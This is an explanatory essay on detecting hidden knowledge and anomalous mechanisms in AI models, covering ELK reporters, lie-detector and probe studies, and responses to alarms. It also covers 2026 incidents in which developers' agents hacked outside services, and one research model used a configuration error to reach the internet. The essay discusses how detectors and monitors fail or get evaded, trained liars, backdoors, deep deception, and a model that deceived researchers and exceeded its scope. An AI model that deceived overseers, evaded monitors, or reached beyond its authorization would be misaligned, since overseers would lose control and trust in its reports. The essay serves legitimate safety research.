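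A model's internal representations can also change without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a 27-billion-parameter model. They found a direction in its activations that separated true from false answers to basic questions. To check that they weren't just tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, they included "opposite day" prompts, in which it was supposed to answer every question incorrectly.

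They then replayed conversations that other people and models had written. In one, the model starts by explaining the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the direction had flipped for questions about chakras, so that true answers looked false and vice versa. Results for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A version of the model with 12 billion parameters changed somewhat less, and one with 4 billion hardly changed.

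Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. When the model had to argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the scores flipped each time it switched sides. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. The conversations didn't make the model more capable, so this isn't the gain in capability that Soares has in mind. But a reporter can start giving wrong answers even when neither it nor the model has been modified, so updating the reporter after every training step wouldn't help.

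### Larger models and trained liars

Lies that a prompt asks for seem to become easier to detect as models grow. Soares's worry would look stronger if lies became harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models. The researchers told the models to lie about trivia that they had already answered correctly. One detector was a probe on the answer itself, and another was a probe on the model's reply when the researchers asked whether it had lied. A third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was another AI that read the model's written reasoning along with its answer.

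But Cooney and colleagues trained the first three detectors from scratch for each model. Their results suggest that a new reporter may be easier to build for a more capable model, which would help Christiano's argument. They don't show that an old reporter would keep working as its model became more capable.

The researchers then trained models to lie. They made 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter models, each with a hidden behavior that it denied when asked. One version believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, then said that it didn't know the user's gender. The translations are evidence that the model held the belief and was therefore lying when it denied it. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may believe it or may just be repeating a trained response, and it isn't lying in either case.

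On these models, the balanced accuracy of the three trained detectors fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing gets 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. The probe that followed the question about lying held up best.

The AI that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. This method also works only while models reason in ways others can follow. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors.

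Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful alongside other auditing tools. ARC needs something closer to confident claims because it wants to optimize against the reporter's answers.

Other work on model size gives mixed evidence. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), ordinary probes scored 0.759 on a model with 4 billion parameters, 0.609 on one with 12 billion and 0.485 on one with 27 billion. Narrow training data seem to have caused this decline, because probes trained on prompts in more varied styles scored 0.979 on the 4-billion model and 0.983 on the 27-billion one. But the improved probes may also have learned to detect the wrong thing, since they reacted to prompts that asked for deception whether or not the model's answer was deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested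 probes for falsehoods on nine models, and every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to ARC's plan because it covers models trained with a lie detector. When the researchers set the detector to catch at least 90% of lies, deception fell substantially at every model size, and larger models tended to tell fewer undetected lies. With a laxer setting, the benefit of size was no longer clear for one of the two model families. This fits the finding about monitors that a model learns to evade, since training can reward the lies that a lax detector misses.

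### Getting the model to reveal what it knows

Some researchers try to extract hidden knowledge from a model without training a truth probe. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The word appeared in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. The researchers recovered it both from the model's behavior and with tools that read its internal state. They present this as a proof of concept, and a single hidden word is much easier to look for than a plan nobody suspects.

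*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona within the model that can draw on the model's internal states and report on them, instead of building a separate decoder. This persona should gain abilities along with the model, so it might never fall behind it. But developers would have to keep the persona honest through the same jump in abilities, which is the last of Soares's obstacles.

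In all of these experiments, the researchers had to know the right answers, or be able to check them, to score the results. So none of the experiments tests a model whose important concepts have no human counterpart, which is the case that ELK is for. No one has followed a reporter through a large, fast gain in general ability, let alone one from outside training. Cooney and colleagues did not train their lying models to beat the detectors, and they don't know whether the improvement with size holds for lies that a model has learned in training.

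### AIs that the AI builds

Even a reporter that stayed accurate through all of this would be attached to one AI, and that AI might hand its work to another. Matolcsi raised this problem in his criticism of ARC. If the AI guarding the vault can design a new AI or hire people to do part of the job, saying that these helpers follow their goals explains its success without showing whether they use legitimate means.

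Christiano agreed in a 2026 reply. He wrote that when an AI builds another AI, both people and the AI that built it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC can't guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the AIs it builds, or at anything else. ARC would try to help AIs that do alignment research as it tries to help human researchers, by giving them better alignment methods. He described ARC's agenda as a way to align systems in the current paradigm and said it doesn't guarantee that all future AIs will be aligned.

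This also limits Christiano's 2022 answer about new algorithms. An AI that redesigns its own thinking faces much the same problem as one that builds a successor, and in both cases he is counting on an aligned AI to try to solve it. So even if his program worked, it would produce an AI that tried to stay aligned through such changes but might fail.

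## How an anomaly detector recognizes an unusual mechanism

A reporter has to put an AI's knowledge into human terms and keep doing so as the AI changes. An anomaly detector only has to detect that the AI produced an output in a different way than before, which should be easier. But people then learn only that something is different, not what is different or whether it is harmful.

### From trusted cases to a test

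In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano describes a procedure that comes down to three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the model predicts that the diamond will look safe on camera and people are sure that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation of why the model makes this prediction on those cases.
3. Take a new case in which the model again predicts a safe-looking diamond, and test whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, flag the case.

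The prediction needs an explanation because its pattern is so specific. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, the views from several cameras have to be consistent, and the diamond has to stay the same over time. Christiano wants an explanation that shows how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce the pattern. Training could also explain it, since engineers trained the model to match reality and real diamonds behave this way, but he wants an explanation that leaves training out.

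Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. The usual explanation for why a diamond appears on camera, that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, still fails. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance removed all of them, and the arrangement is the same only because the robber planned it. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. If someone managed it, he thinks we could plausibly say they hadn't stolen the diamond.

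He also gives a more general version. Let *f* be a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond looks. On the trusted cases, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted cases.

A real explanation would have many parts, and some of them might be bad. For example, even if nobody tampered with a camera in the trusted cases, the model may have given tampering a small probability, so a complete explanation would include it. The parts have no labels, so nobody can pick out the bad ones by looking. Christiano proposes a test that needs only an upper limit, ε, on how much of the trusted behavior the bad parts could explain. Any selection of parts that explains at least 1 − ε of that behavior could be the complete set of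 good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one such selection fails to explain it.

Here is an invented example with ε set at 0.1%. The descriptions are for the reader, and the software would work with only four unnamed parts.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted behavior | Can a selection leave it out? | New case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | no | passes |
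| A locked door stops a thief | 4.92% | no | passes |
| Someone fakes the picture | 0.05% | yes | flagged |
| A guard dog stops a thief | 0.03% | yes | flagged |

The test flags the fake picture without anyone having to recognize it as fake. It also flags the guard dog, which is harmless but too rare for the test to distinguish from tampering. In Christiano's extreme version, the normal reason consists of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, and ε is one in a billion, so even an ordinary case could be flagged. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons match the usual mixture. The test also requires that an explanation divide into parts that are something like the terms of a sum, because software that could arbitrarily sort individual cases into good and bad would make the test useless.

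Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, suspected that the detector would have to be a second AI, which might need a third to check it. Christiano replied that he instead imagines a detector that searches for an explanation, and then for a part of it that covers the trusted cases but not the new one. A computer can check a proposed solution to either problem, so he expects these searches to be easier to do safely than training another AI to decide what looks strange. Checking the solutions requires a definition of explanation precise enough for a computer to apply.

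### Unusual inputs and unlisted motives

Factories already use a simpler kind of anomaly detection. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Mark Xu describes a factory that measures each widget and throws out any that are far from average. Nobody has to know in advance what a bad widget looks like. ARC wants to apply this approach to a model's reasoning, because an AI's dangerous outputs may look normal by every measurement people can make.

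A model can handle an unusual input with its usual reasoning. One that has learned to add, for example, can use the same method on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and Xu wouldn't want the detector to flag it. An ordinary-looking input can also set off an unusual mechanism. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose, which may be a harmless-looking phrase. Christiano suggests backdoors as a test for detectors, with the defender committing to a method before the attacker decides how to insert one. He also suggests cases that arise naturally, such as a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer and be predicting what a character without it would say. A good detector should be able to distinguish these cases even though the output is the same.

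An anomaly detector can work without a list of bad motives. Christiano imagines an AI that makes honest predictions but suspects it is living in a simulation. It concludes that whoever runs the simulation wants to influence AIs like itself by introducing errors at important moments, so at those moments it starts predicting the errors. Few developers would think to train a classifier to detect this reasoning. An anomaly detector might still catch it, because the reasoning didn't affect the AI's outputs in the trusted cases.

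All of this assumes that software can tell two mechanisms apart whenever they differ. Christiano illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. If *n* is prime, then *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *x*. A few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass this test. So a number can pass because it is prime or by a kind of coincidence, and mathematicians have a fast way to tell which. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, and he asked for counterexamples. But he pointed out that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that a fast way to separate its mechanisms would exist but be very hard to find. A large neural network might present the same difficulty even if nobody scrambled it on purpose.

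### An AI that always had the same reason

Filan objected to Xu that an AI could make the same plan every morning: behave well until day 50, then take over. It would check the date each day, behaving well on day 3 and attacking on day 50. The plan would be the same on both days, so the detector may have nothing anomalous to flag.

Xu replied that the explanation has to show why the AI behaved well in the trusted cases. Anyone examining this AI would see that it was ready to attack, and would ask why it never did. It never attacked because the check always found that the date was earlier than day 50. The explanation therefore includes this fact, which stops being true on day 50. The detector can flag the change without knowing what the AI is about to do.

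Vikrant Varma raised a similar objection under the 2022 post, arguing that if an AI's honest outputs in training come from deceptive reasoning, that reasoning is already part of the normal explanation. Christiano's reply is more exact than Xu's. Suppose the AI decides in every case whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers, and always decides to tell the truth on the trusted cases. A selection of parts can replace this decision with a constant, "tell the truth", and still explain all the trusted behavior. This selection doesn't explain a later decision to lie, so the detector flags the lie.

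The detector is designed to raise the alarm if any acceptable explanation covers the trusted cases but misses the new one, even if another explanation covers both. So an AI that only ever wants power isn't cleared just because "it did whatever would gain it power" explains both its honesty and its betrayal. ARC also wouldn't accept this explanation as it stands, because it skips the steps by which the weights produce each output.

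Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, still doubts that anyone can draw this line in the right place. He expects many false alarms if developers define the usual reason narrowly. If they define it broadly, an AI that betrays people is acting for its usual reason, because it has always taken whatever action is most useful for gaining power. The AI may also have been subverting its developers in small ways they didn't notice, which would weaken Christiano's reply. For instance, if it cheats unnoticed in 0.2% of the trusted cases and ε is 0.1%, every acceptable explanation has to include the cheating, and the detector may treat more of it as normal. So the procedure depends heavily on the trusted cases being free of such behavior.

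Ramana Kumar also objected that the model might have its own strange version of object permanence, which matched ours throughout the trusted cases but also applied to some clever fake. The normal explanation would then cover the fake. Christiano was willing to assume that a model's concepts could be arbitrarily strange, but he couldn't construct a concrete case like this and tentatively thought it was impossible. Kumar also complained that the approach was unfalsifiable, because any model that "knows" the diamond is gone must, almost by definition, have a different explanation for its prediction. Christiano disagreed, because if ARC solved the practical problems, researchers could try the method on backdoors and real tampering and see whether it failed. I think Kumar's complaint fairly described the situation in 2022, when nobody had a detector to test, but it doesn't count against the method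 itself.

### How harmless novelty sets off alarms

Xu's answer about day 50 creates a new problem. If a detector flags everything that was constant in the trusted cases and then changed, it will flag a great deal. In his example, an AI's trusted cases all came from before 2024, so on January 1, 2024, the year takes a value the AI has never seen.

He divides the problem into an easier version, where new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, and a harder version, where the world changes. In the easier version, a mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted cases is probably very rare, so a detector that flags every new mechanism should raise a false alarm on the order of once in a million cases. More trusted cases would lower the rate further.

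The difference matters because real attacks would presumably be rare. Suppose the vault's AI makes a million decisions a month, and ten of them involve tampering. Even a detector that caught all ten would also flag every harmless decision that involves a mechanism absent from the trusted cases.

| Harmless decisions with a new mechanism | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
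|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good at catching tampering in every row. The rows differ in how often something harmless is new. If that happens in even one decision in a hundred, people would have to look through about a thousand alarms to find one caused by tampering.

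Matolcsi expects something closer to the bottom of the table. In his example, nobody used nanobots in the trusted cases. Then a robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, so the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as the usual reason for a safe diamond and still flag tampering. He reports that others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but thought they would have to be fairly outlandish. He suspected that a robber with a slightly different type of drill might be enough to cause one. He also wonders whether the disagreement is meaningful, since nobody is close to having a working algorithm whose alarms they could count.

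A broader idea of "the same reasoning" would reduce the false alarms. An AI journalist could report on a coup it had never imagined by looking at events and describing them, as it always does. Xu hopes this would count as normal and making up a story would not. But Filan pointed out that an AI running an army during the coup, or a person learning chess, has to think about new problems, and that this thinking shares only very general principles with what came before. At that level of generality, an AI that waits for a chance to take over and then takes it might also count as using the same reasoning throughout. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

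### Safe for any reason, visible for the normal one

ARC's answer is to apply the detector only to why the diamond appears on camera, because people don't much mind how the AI protects it. Another commenter gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure anyone for the normal reason because no such cure existed before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for a new one.

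To separate the two, the 2022 post adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version, the diamond is there in half the trusted cases, and each sensor is on in half of them. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 25% of cases. Both are actually on in about 50%, because the diamond sets off both. Any explanation of the trusted cases has to include this common cause.

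Now a robber arrives for the first time, and the AI has five levers, each costing a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops him, and the other two each turn on one of the two sensors. Faking the result costs two dollars and protecting the diamond costs three, so a search for the cheapest plan will choose the fake.

A simple detector would flag both plans, since the AI has never built a wall or pulled levers four and five. The improved detector flags a plan if it can find an explanation that covers 99.9% of the trusted behavior and explains why each sensor is on in the new case, but not why both are on together. It flags the fake because two separate faults almost never coincided in the trusted cases, so an explanation can leave out the possibility that they happen together. It doesn't flag the wall because an explanation has to include the wall to show why either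 sensor is on, and once the diamond is safe, the usual common cause turns on both.

Filan asked whether the AI's intention might also be a common cause. If the AI wants both sensors to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants, then that intention explains both readings. Xu answered that the explanation has to show how the AI acted on each sensor, and that these are still two separate acts, though he admitted that this part was confusing. The argument would also fail if a single act could corrupt both sensors, for example by taking over a computer that reads both.

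By the time Matolcsi left ARC in early 2025, the proposal had changed. A detector could delete some of the AI's actions, use the predictor to work out what the cameras would then show, and look for contradictions. Tampering carried out halfway may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, whereas the cameras will still agree if an honest defense is left unfinished, even if the diamond is lost. Matolcsi considers this clever but sees no clear connection with explanations. Even 20 actions have over a million subsets, though he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with that.

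Matolcsi's more serious objection is that the test can penalize an honest AI. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all. If the detector deletes half of the AI's actions, the robber tampers with half of the cameras, and the pictures contradict each other. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution for it.

### Deception from ordinary thoughts

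In 2023, Soares described a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. He imagines an AI that designs biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads toward deceiving them. The AI notices that the laboratory takes longer to start work when the instructions are long. The delay occurs because the operators are reading the instructions, but the AI can't think about that because such thoughts come too close to deception.

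The AI has also learned a useful habit of restating a problem in abstract terms when it gets stuck, solving that version, and translating the answer back. Here it turns the laboratory into a diagram of points and links, some of which happen to represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. It finds that it should send about a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. The plan gets around the operators, but no single step looks like deception, and the AI's internal censor has never operated on abstract diagrams.

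Soares uses the story to illustrate the critics' argument that an AI which is good at spotting advantages will also spot the advantage of deceiving its operators. He doesn't offer it as evidence, and he considers the details unlikely. In the story, the AI can spot this advantage through ordinary habits of thought, which developers can't train away without making it less intelligent.

He was addressing people who plan to penalize deception, and he said he didn't mean the essay as a criticism of approaches like ELK. He even thought a worst-case solution to ELK would teach us something about the problem. But his argument bears on anomaly detection. Every habit in the story would have appeared many times in trusted cases, so a detector that examined them one at a time would find nothing new. If it flagged each new combination of habits, it would also flag most of the AI's good ideas.

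ARC's narrower test might avoid this choice, because it examines why the result looks good rather than how the AI thought of it. In the trusted cases, operators approve a request because they have read it and found nothing wrong. In the story, they would approve it because they read it less carefully, which is a different reason even if the steps that led to it were innocent. But the test would work only if careless approval was rare in the trusted cases, and it might not be rare in a busy laboratory.

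A reply to Soares, *thoughts on solving deep deception*, argues that training against deceptive thoughts fails because it is too loosely connected to people's wish not to be deceived. It suggests a training process that specifies the model's goals much more strongly. That would help, but Soares's complaint has always been that nobody knows how to do it.

### Detectors tested on quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors on real language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used the kind of model that Mallen and colleagues had built, which answers correctly for Alice and follows an unreliable rule for Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions alone, then had to pick out Bob's cases among hard questions from both.

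EleutherAI reports that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of this test. But a detector could do well on that version just by noticing whether the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave the models 16 names that called for Alice's behavior and 16 that called for Bob's, and they tested the detectors only on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted cases. These changes made detection harder or no easier on most sets of questions.

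The researchers tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on subjects such as city populations, science and the sentiment of a text. Some detectors used the models' activations, and others estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. A typical scoring method measured how far a case lay from the average of the trusted cases, adjusted for how much those cases vary. Among detectors that learned only from trusted cases, the best average score was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. With access to the unlabeled test questions as well, the best averages rose to 0.936 and 0.791.

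These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores on Llama arose because it never learned to treat Bob differently on a few sets of questions, so there was nothing to detect. But it did learn to do so on the population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still did badly there.

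Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and in those cases the output is the same whoever is asking. The best detector on Mistral scored 0.926 on these cases, almost as high as the 0.964 it scored when the answers differed. This supports the idea behind the method, because the detector was picking up something about how the model was working and not just a wrong answer. But it may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt, and a dangerous AI might not provide such a clue.

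Harmless novelty may also have lowered the detectors' scores on the science questions. By accident, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues think this shift may be part of the reason scores on Mistral averaged 0.524, barely better than guessing.

Using several detectors together may not help much. The scores of the main activation-based detectors were highly correlated across tasks (0.97 and 0.99), which suggests that they were all detecting the same difference. Detectors that measured effects on the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results.

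An AUROC of 0.85 may also sound better than it is, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with this AUROC that catches 90% of anomalies also flags about 43% of normal cases. With ten real attacks in a million decisions, that would mean over 400,000 false alarms. Johnston and colleagues similarly think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

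Access to the unlabeled test questions probably helped more here than it would in practice. Bob follows one fixed rule on each task, so every example of his behavior gives information about the rest. As EleutherAI points out, this advantage could disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind, as people would expect from an AI that attacks only once.

None of these detectors carries out Christiano's procedure, because none of them looks for an explanation. They measure whether a network's internal numbers are unusual, which works only if an unusual mechanism makes those numbers unusual. Their successes and failures are therefore only weak evidence about whether ARC's plan would work. They do give ARC a baseline to beat, and on arithmetic they are already close to perfect.

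## What overseers can do after the detector has fired

An anomaly detector can show people that an AI produced an output in an unusual way. They then have to decide what to do, often without knowing what was unusual. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that triggered the detector. He allows that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations. Shutting the system down could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case well enough to correct the AI.

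### Six responses and their limits

The easiest response is to discard the output. If the detector flags a plan for the vault, the owner can reject it and use another. This works only if the detector fires before anyone carries out the plan and a harmless alternative exists. But the AI that proposed the plan hasn't changed, so it may propose similar ones, and with enough attempts one will probably get past the detector.

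Investigating the alarm could show whether it was false and, if not, what caused it. Investigators need time, good records, and the ability to understand what they find. If the AI under investigation is very capable, they would probably also need help from other AIs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that people may not be able to tell an assistant that has identified a real threat from one that is "crying wolf". Even if the investigation succeeds, people will know what caused the alarm but not necessarily how to fix it.

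Developers can also retrain the model by penalizing what it did in the flagged case. They need to know what it should have done instead, and the correction has to carry over to cases they haven't found. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He argues that an AI may first realize it could defeat its programmers and take over when it is already fully dangerous, so developers could only train it beforehand on a toy version of that situation. He expects this training to produce "local patches" that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence thinking very different thoughts.

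To go back to an earlier model, developers need a saved copy without the fault and users who will accept weaker abilities. A copy from before the first alarm isn't necessarily safe, because it may have had the same bad goal and never met a situation in which acting on it seemed worthwhile. If developers then repeat the training that led to the alarm, they will probably get the same fault, so they have to change something in the training and may not know what to change.

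Overseers can stop work on the system, which prevents further harm if the alarm comes early enough and they have the authority to act. But Yudkowsky argues that people could know a medium-strength AI is planning to kill them and still not know how to build a stronger one that isn't. In his example, DeepMind refuses to run such a system, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later.

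A developer that stops may also have to persuade its competitors to stop. It needs evidence that will convince people who can't inspect the model and who would lose a lot of money by heeding the warning. A report that some software found an unfamiliar mechanism probably won't convince them. Even if everyone agreed to stop, they would still need to use the extra time to find an alignment method. Christiano expects such a delay to last months or years, not decades. He thinks a four-year delay of uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

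Yudkowsky is right that detecting a problem doesn't tell developers how to build a model without it, but they can use the detector to look for a way. With a good detector, they could train models in several ways, compare how often each model sets it off, and keep the training method that does so least. This would give them a safer model only if they end up selecting models that lack the problem, rather than models that hide it from the detector.

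### Training until nothing is flagged

Yudkowsky also argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 80 have acceptable goals and 20 would betray them. The detector flags 18 of the bad models and none of the good ones. The developers could throw those 18 away or keep training each one until the detector stopped flagging it. A flag can disappear because the model's goal has improved, or because the goal is still bad but in a form the detector misses. Say the extra training improves the goals of 12 models and leaves the other 6 with bad goals that the detector no longer catches.

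| What developers do | Models left | Bad models left | Share that are bad | Bad models still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% | 18 |
| Discard the flagged models | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Train the flagged models until no flag appears | 100 | 8 | 8% | 0 |

The extra training cut the number of bad models from 20 to 8. But a model picked at random afterward would be more than three times as likely to be bad as one picked after discarding the flagged models. To do as well as discarding, the extra training would have to fix about 98% of the models it was used on. The detector finds nothing wrong in either case, so the developers can no longer use it to tell which situation they are in.

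Discarding flagged models also selects for models that pass, including bad ones the detector misses. If only one model in 1,000 had a good goal, the same detector would flag 90% of the other 999 and miss about 100. Developers who kept training new models until one passed would have about a 99% chance of ending up with a bad one. So discarding helps only if the training method produces good models reasonably often. Christiano fears that every sufficiently capable model might learn to game its training, in which case good models would be rare.

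Developers usually train one frontier model, find problems, and adjust the method for the next, rather than training 100 and throwing away 18. Christiano mentions the phrase "grad student descent" for researchers who keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work better. If developers use the detector to judge what works, they also select for models that get past it, though much more slowly than gradient descent does, because each attempt takes a new training run.

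The figure of 12 out of 18 is invented, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't provide a real one. The real figure presumably depends a lot on the detector. In the research on training models with a lie detector, deception fell substantially when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This suggests that training against a good enough detector can help on balance, at least with current models. Developers could also keep a second detector out of training and use it to check the result. It would be a fair check only if they didn't keep changing the model until it passed that check too.

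### How OpenAI responded in July and August 2026

OpenAI had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later reconstructed that by July 4, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had destabilized an internal server and caused an outage. Staff opened a security incident on July 5. They closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed. About a week later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

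The outage was easy to notice without an anomaly detector, but it was hard to work out what it meant. The security team repaired the server, which did not address the agents that were pursuing their task in unauthorized ways. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research prototype involved and cut off research access to it, according to the company's July 28 update (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had never intended to release this model, so it lost no product by retiring it. Retiring one model also doesn't prevent the same training methods from producing another like it.

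OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. By then, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI hadn't named.

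The attack was only one of the reasons. Preliminary evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. That alarm is about what a model can do, so even a well-behaved model can set it off. The response differs too, because developers can limit who uses the model and what it can access without knowing its goals.

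OpenAI spent much of the pause strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, but it also changed the training. It applied its "core alignment techniques" at more stages, for example by training models to be more honest about their actions. It also improved the reward models, which score a model's behavior during reinforcement learning, to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it trained Astra to respect safety restrictions and refuse harmful requests more reliably.

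This fits Yudkowsky's argument about building. OpenAI knew it had a problem, and it responded by containing the models better and applying more of its existing alignment training. That may have been sensible for models that Christiano doesn't think are close to taking over. But the pause didn't produce a new way to control a model's goals, and two weeks would have been a very short time to find one.

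Training also optimizes against a reward model that detects unsafe behavior, so it will reinforce any bad behavior that helps with the task and goes undetected.

OpenAI now uses classifiers to examine a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and more powerful automated investigators follow up on suspicious cases. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

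This rule suits alarms that nobody can yet explain, because uncertainty leads to a pause. It would be hard to follow with a detector that flagged every harmless novelty. Twenty false alarms a day, each taking the full half hour, would take ten hours to investigate, and people under that pressure might start clearing alarms too easily. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

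Anthropic also paused some of its work. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and a month later it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing an environment keeps a model from learning more bad habits there, but any it has already learned stay in its weights until someone retrains it.

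### The September pause and the withdrawn model

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on October 1.

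The pause lasted 11 days. In a statement carried by ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its repairs included software patches, tighter network restrictions and stronger monitoring. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors. These improvements address the error that let the model out, but not why a model working on an assigned task went looking for a way past its limits. A model that tries and fails is much less dangerous than one that succeeds, but the attempt shows that something is still wrong with the model.

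METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations hadn't verified this. Independent checks matter a great deal if a developer wants to convince its competitors that a danger is real or has been dealt with.

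In late September, OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after a warning from its own pre-release tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for the simpler explanation that the model didn't meet safety standards.

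OpenAI described the problem more mildly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also unhappy with how the model reported its work to users.

Withholding the model succeeded in the limited sense that the public never received it. This was easier because the faults appeared in tests and customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could leave in place. If the model had behaved well until after its release, the company would have had no warning and no time to act. The choice would also have been harder for a business that depended on abilities found only in the new model.

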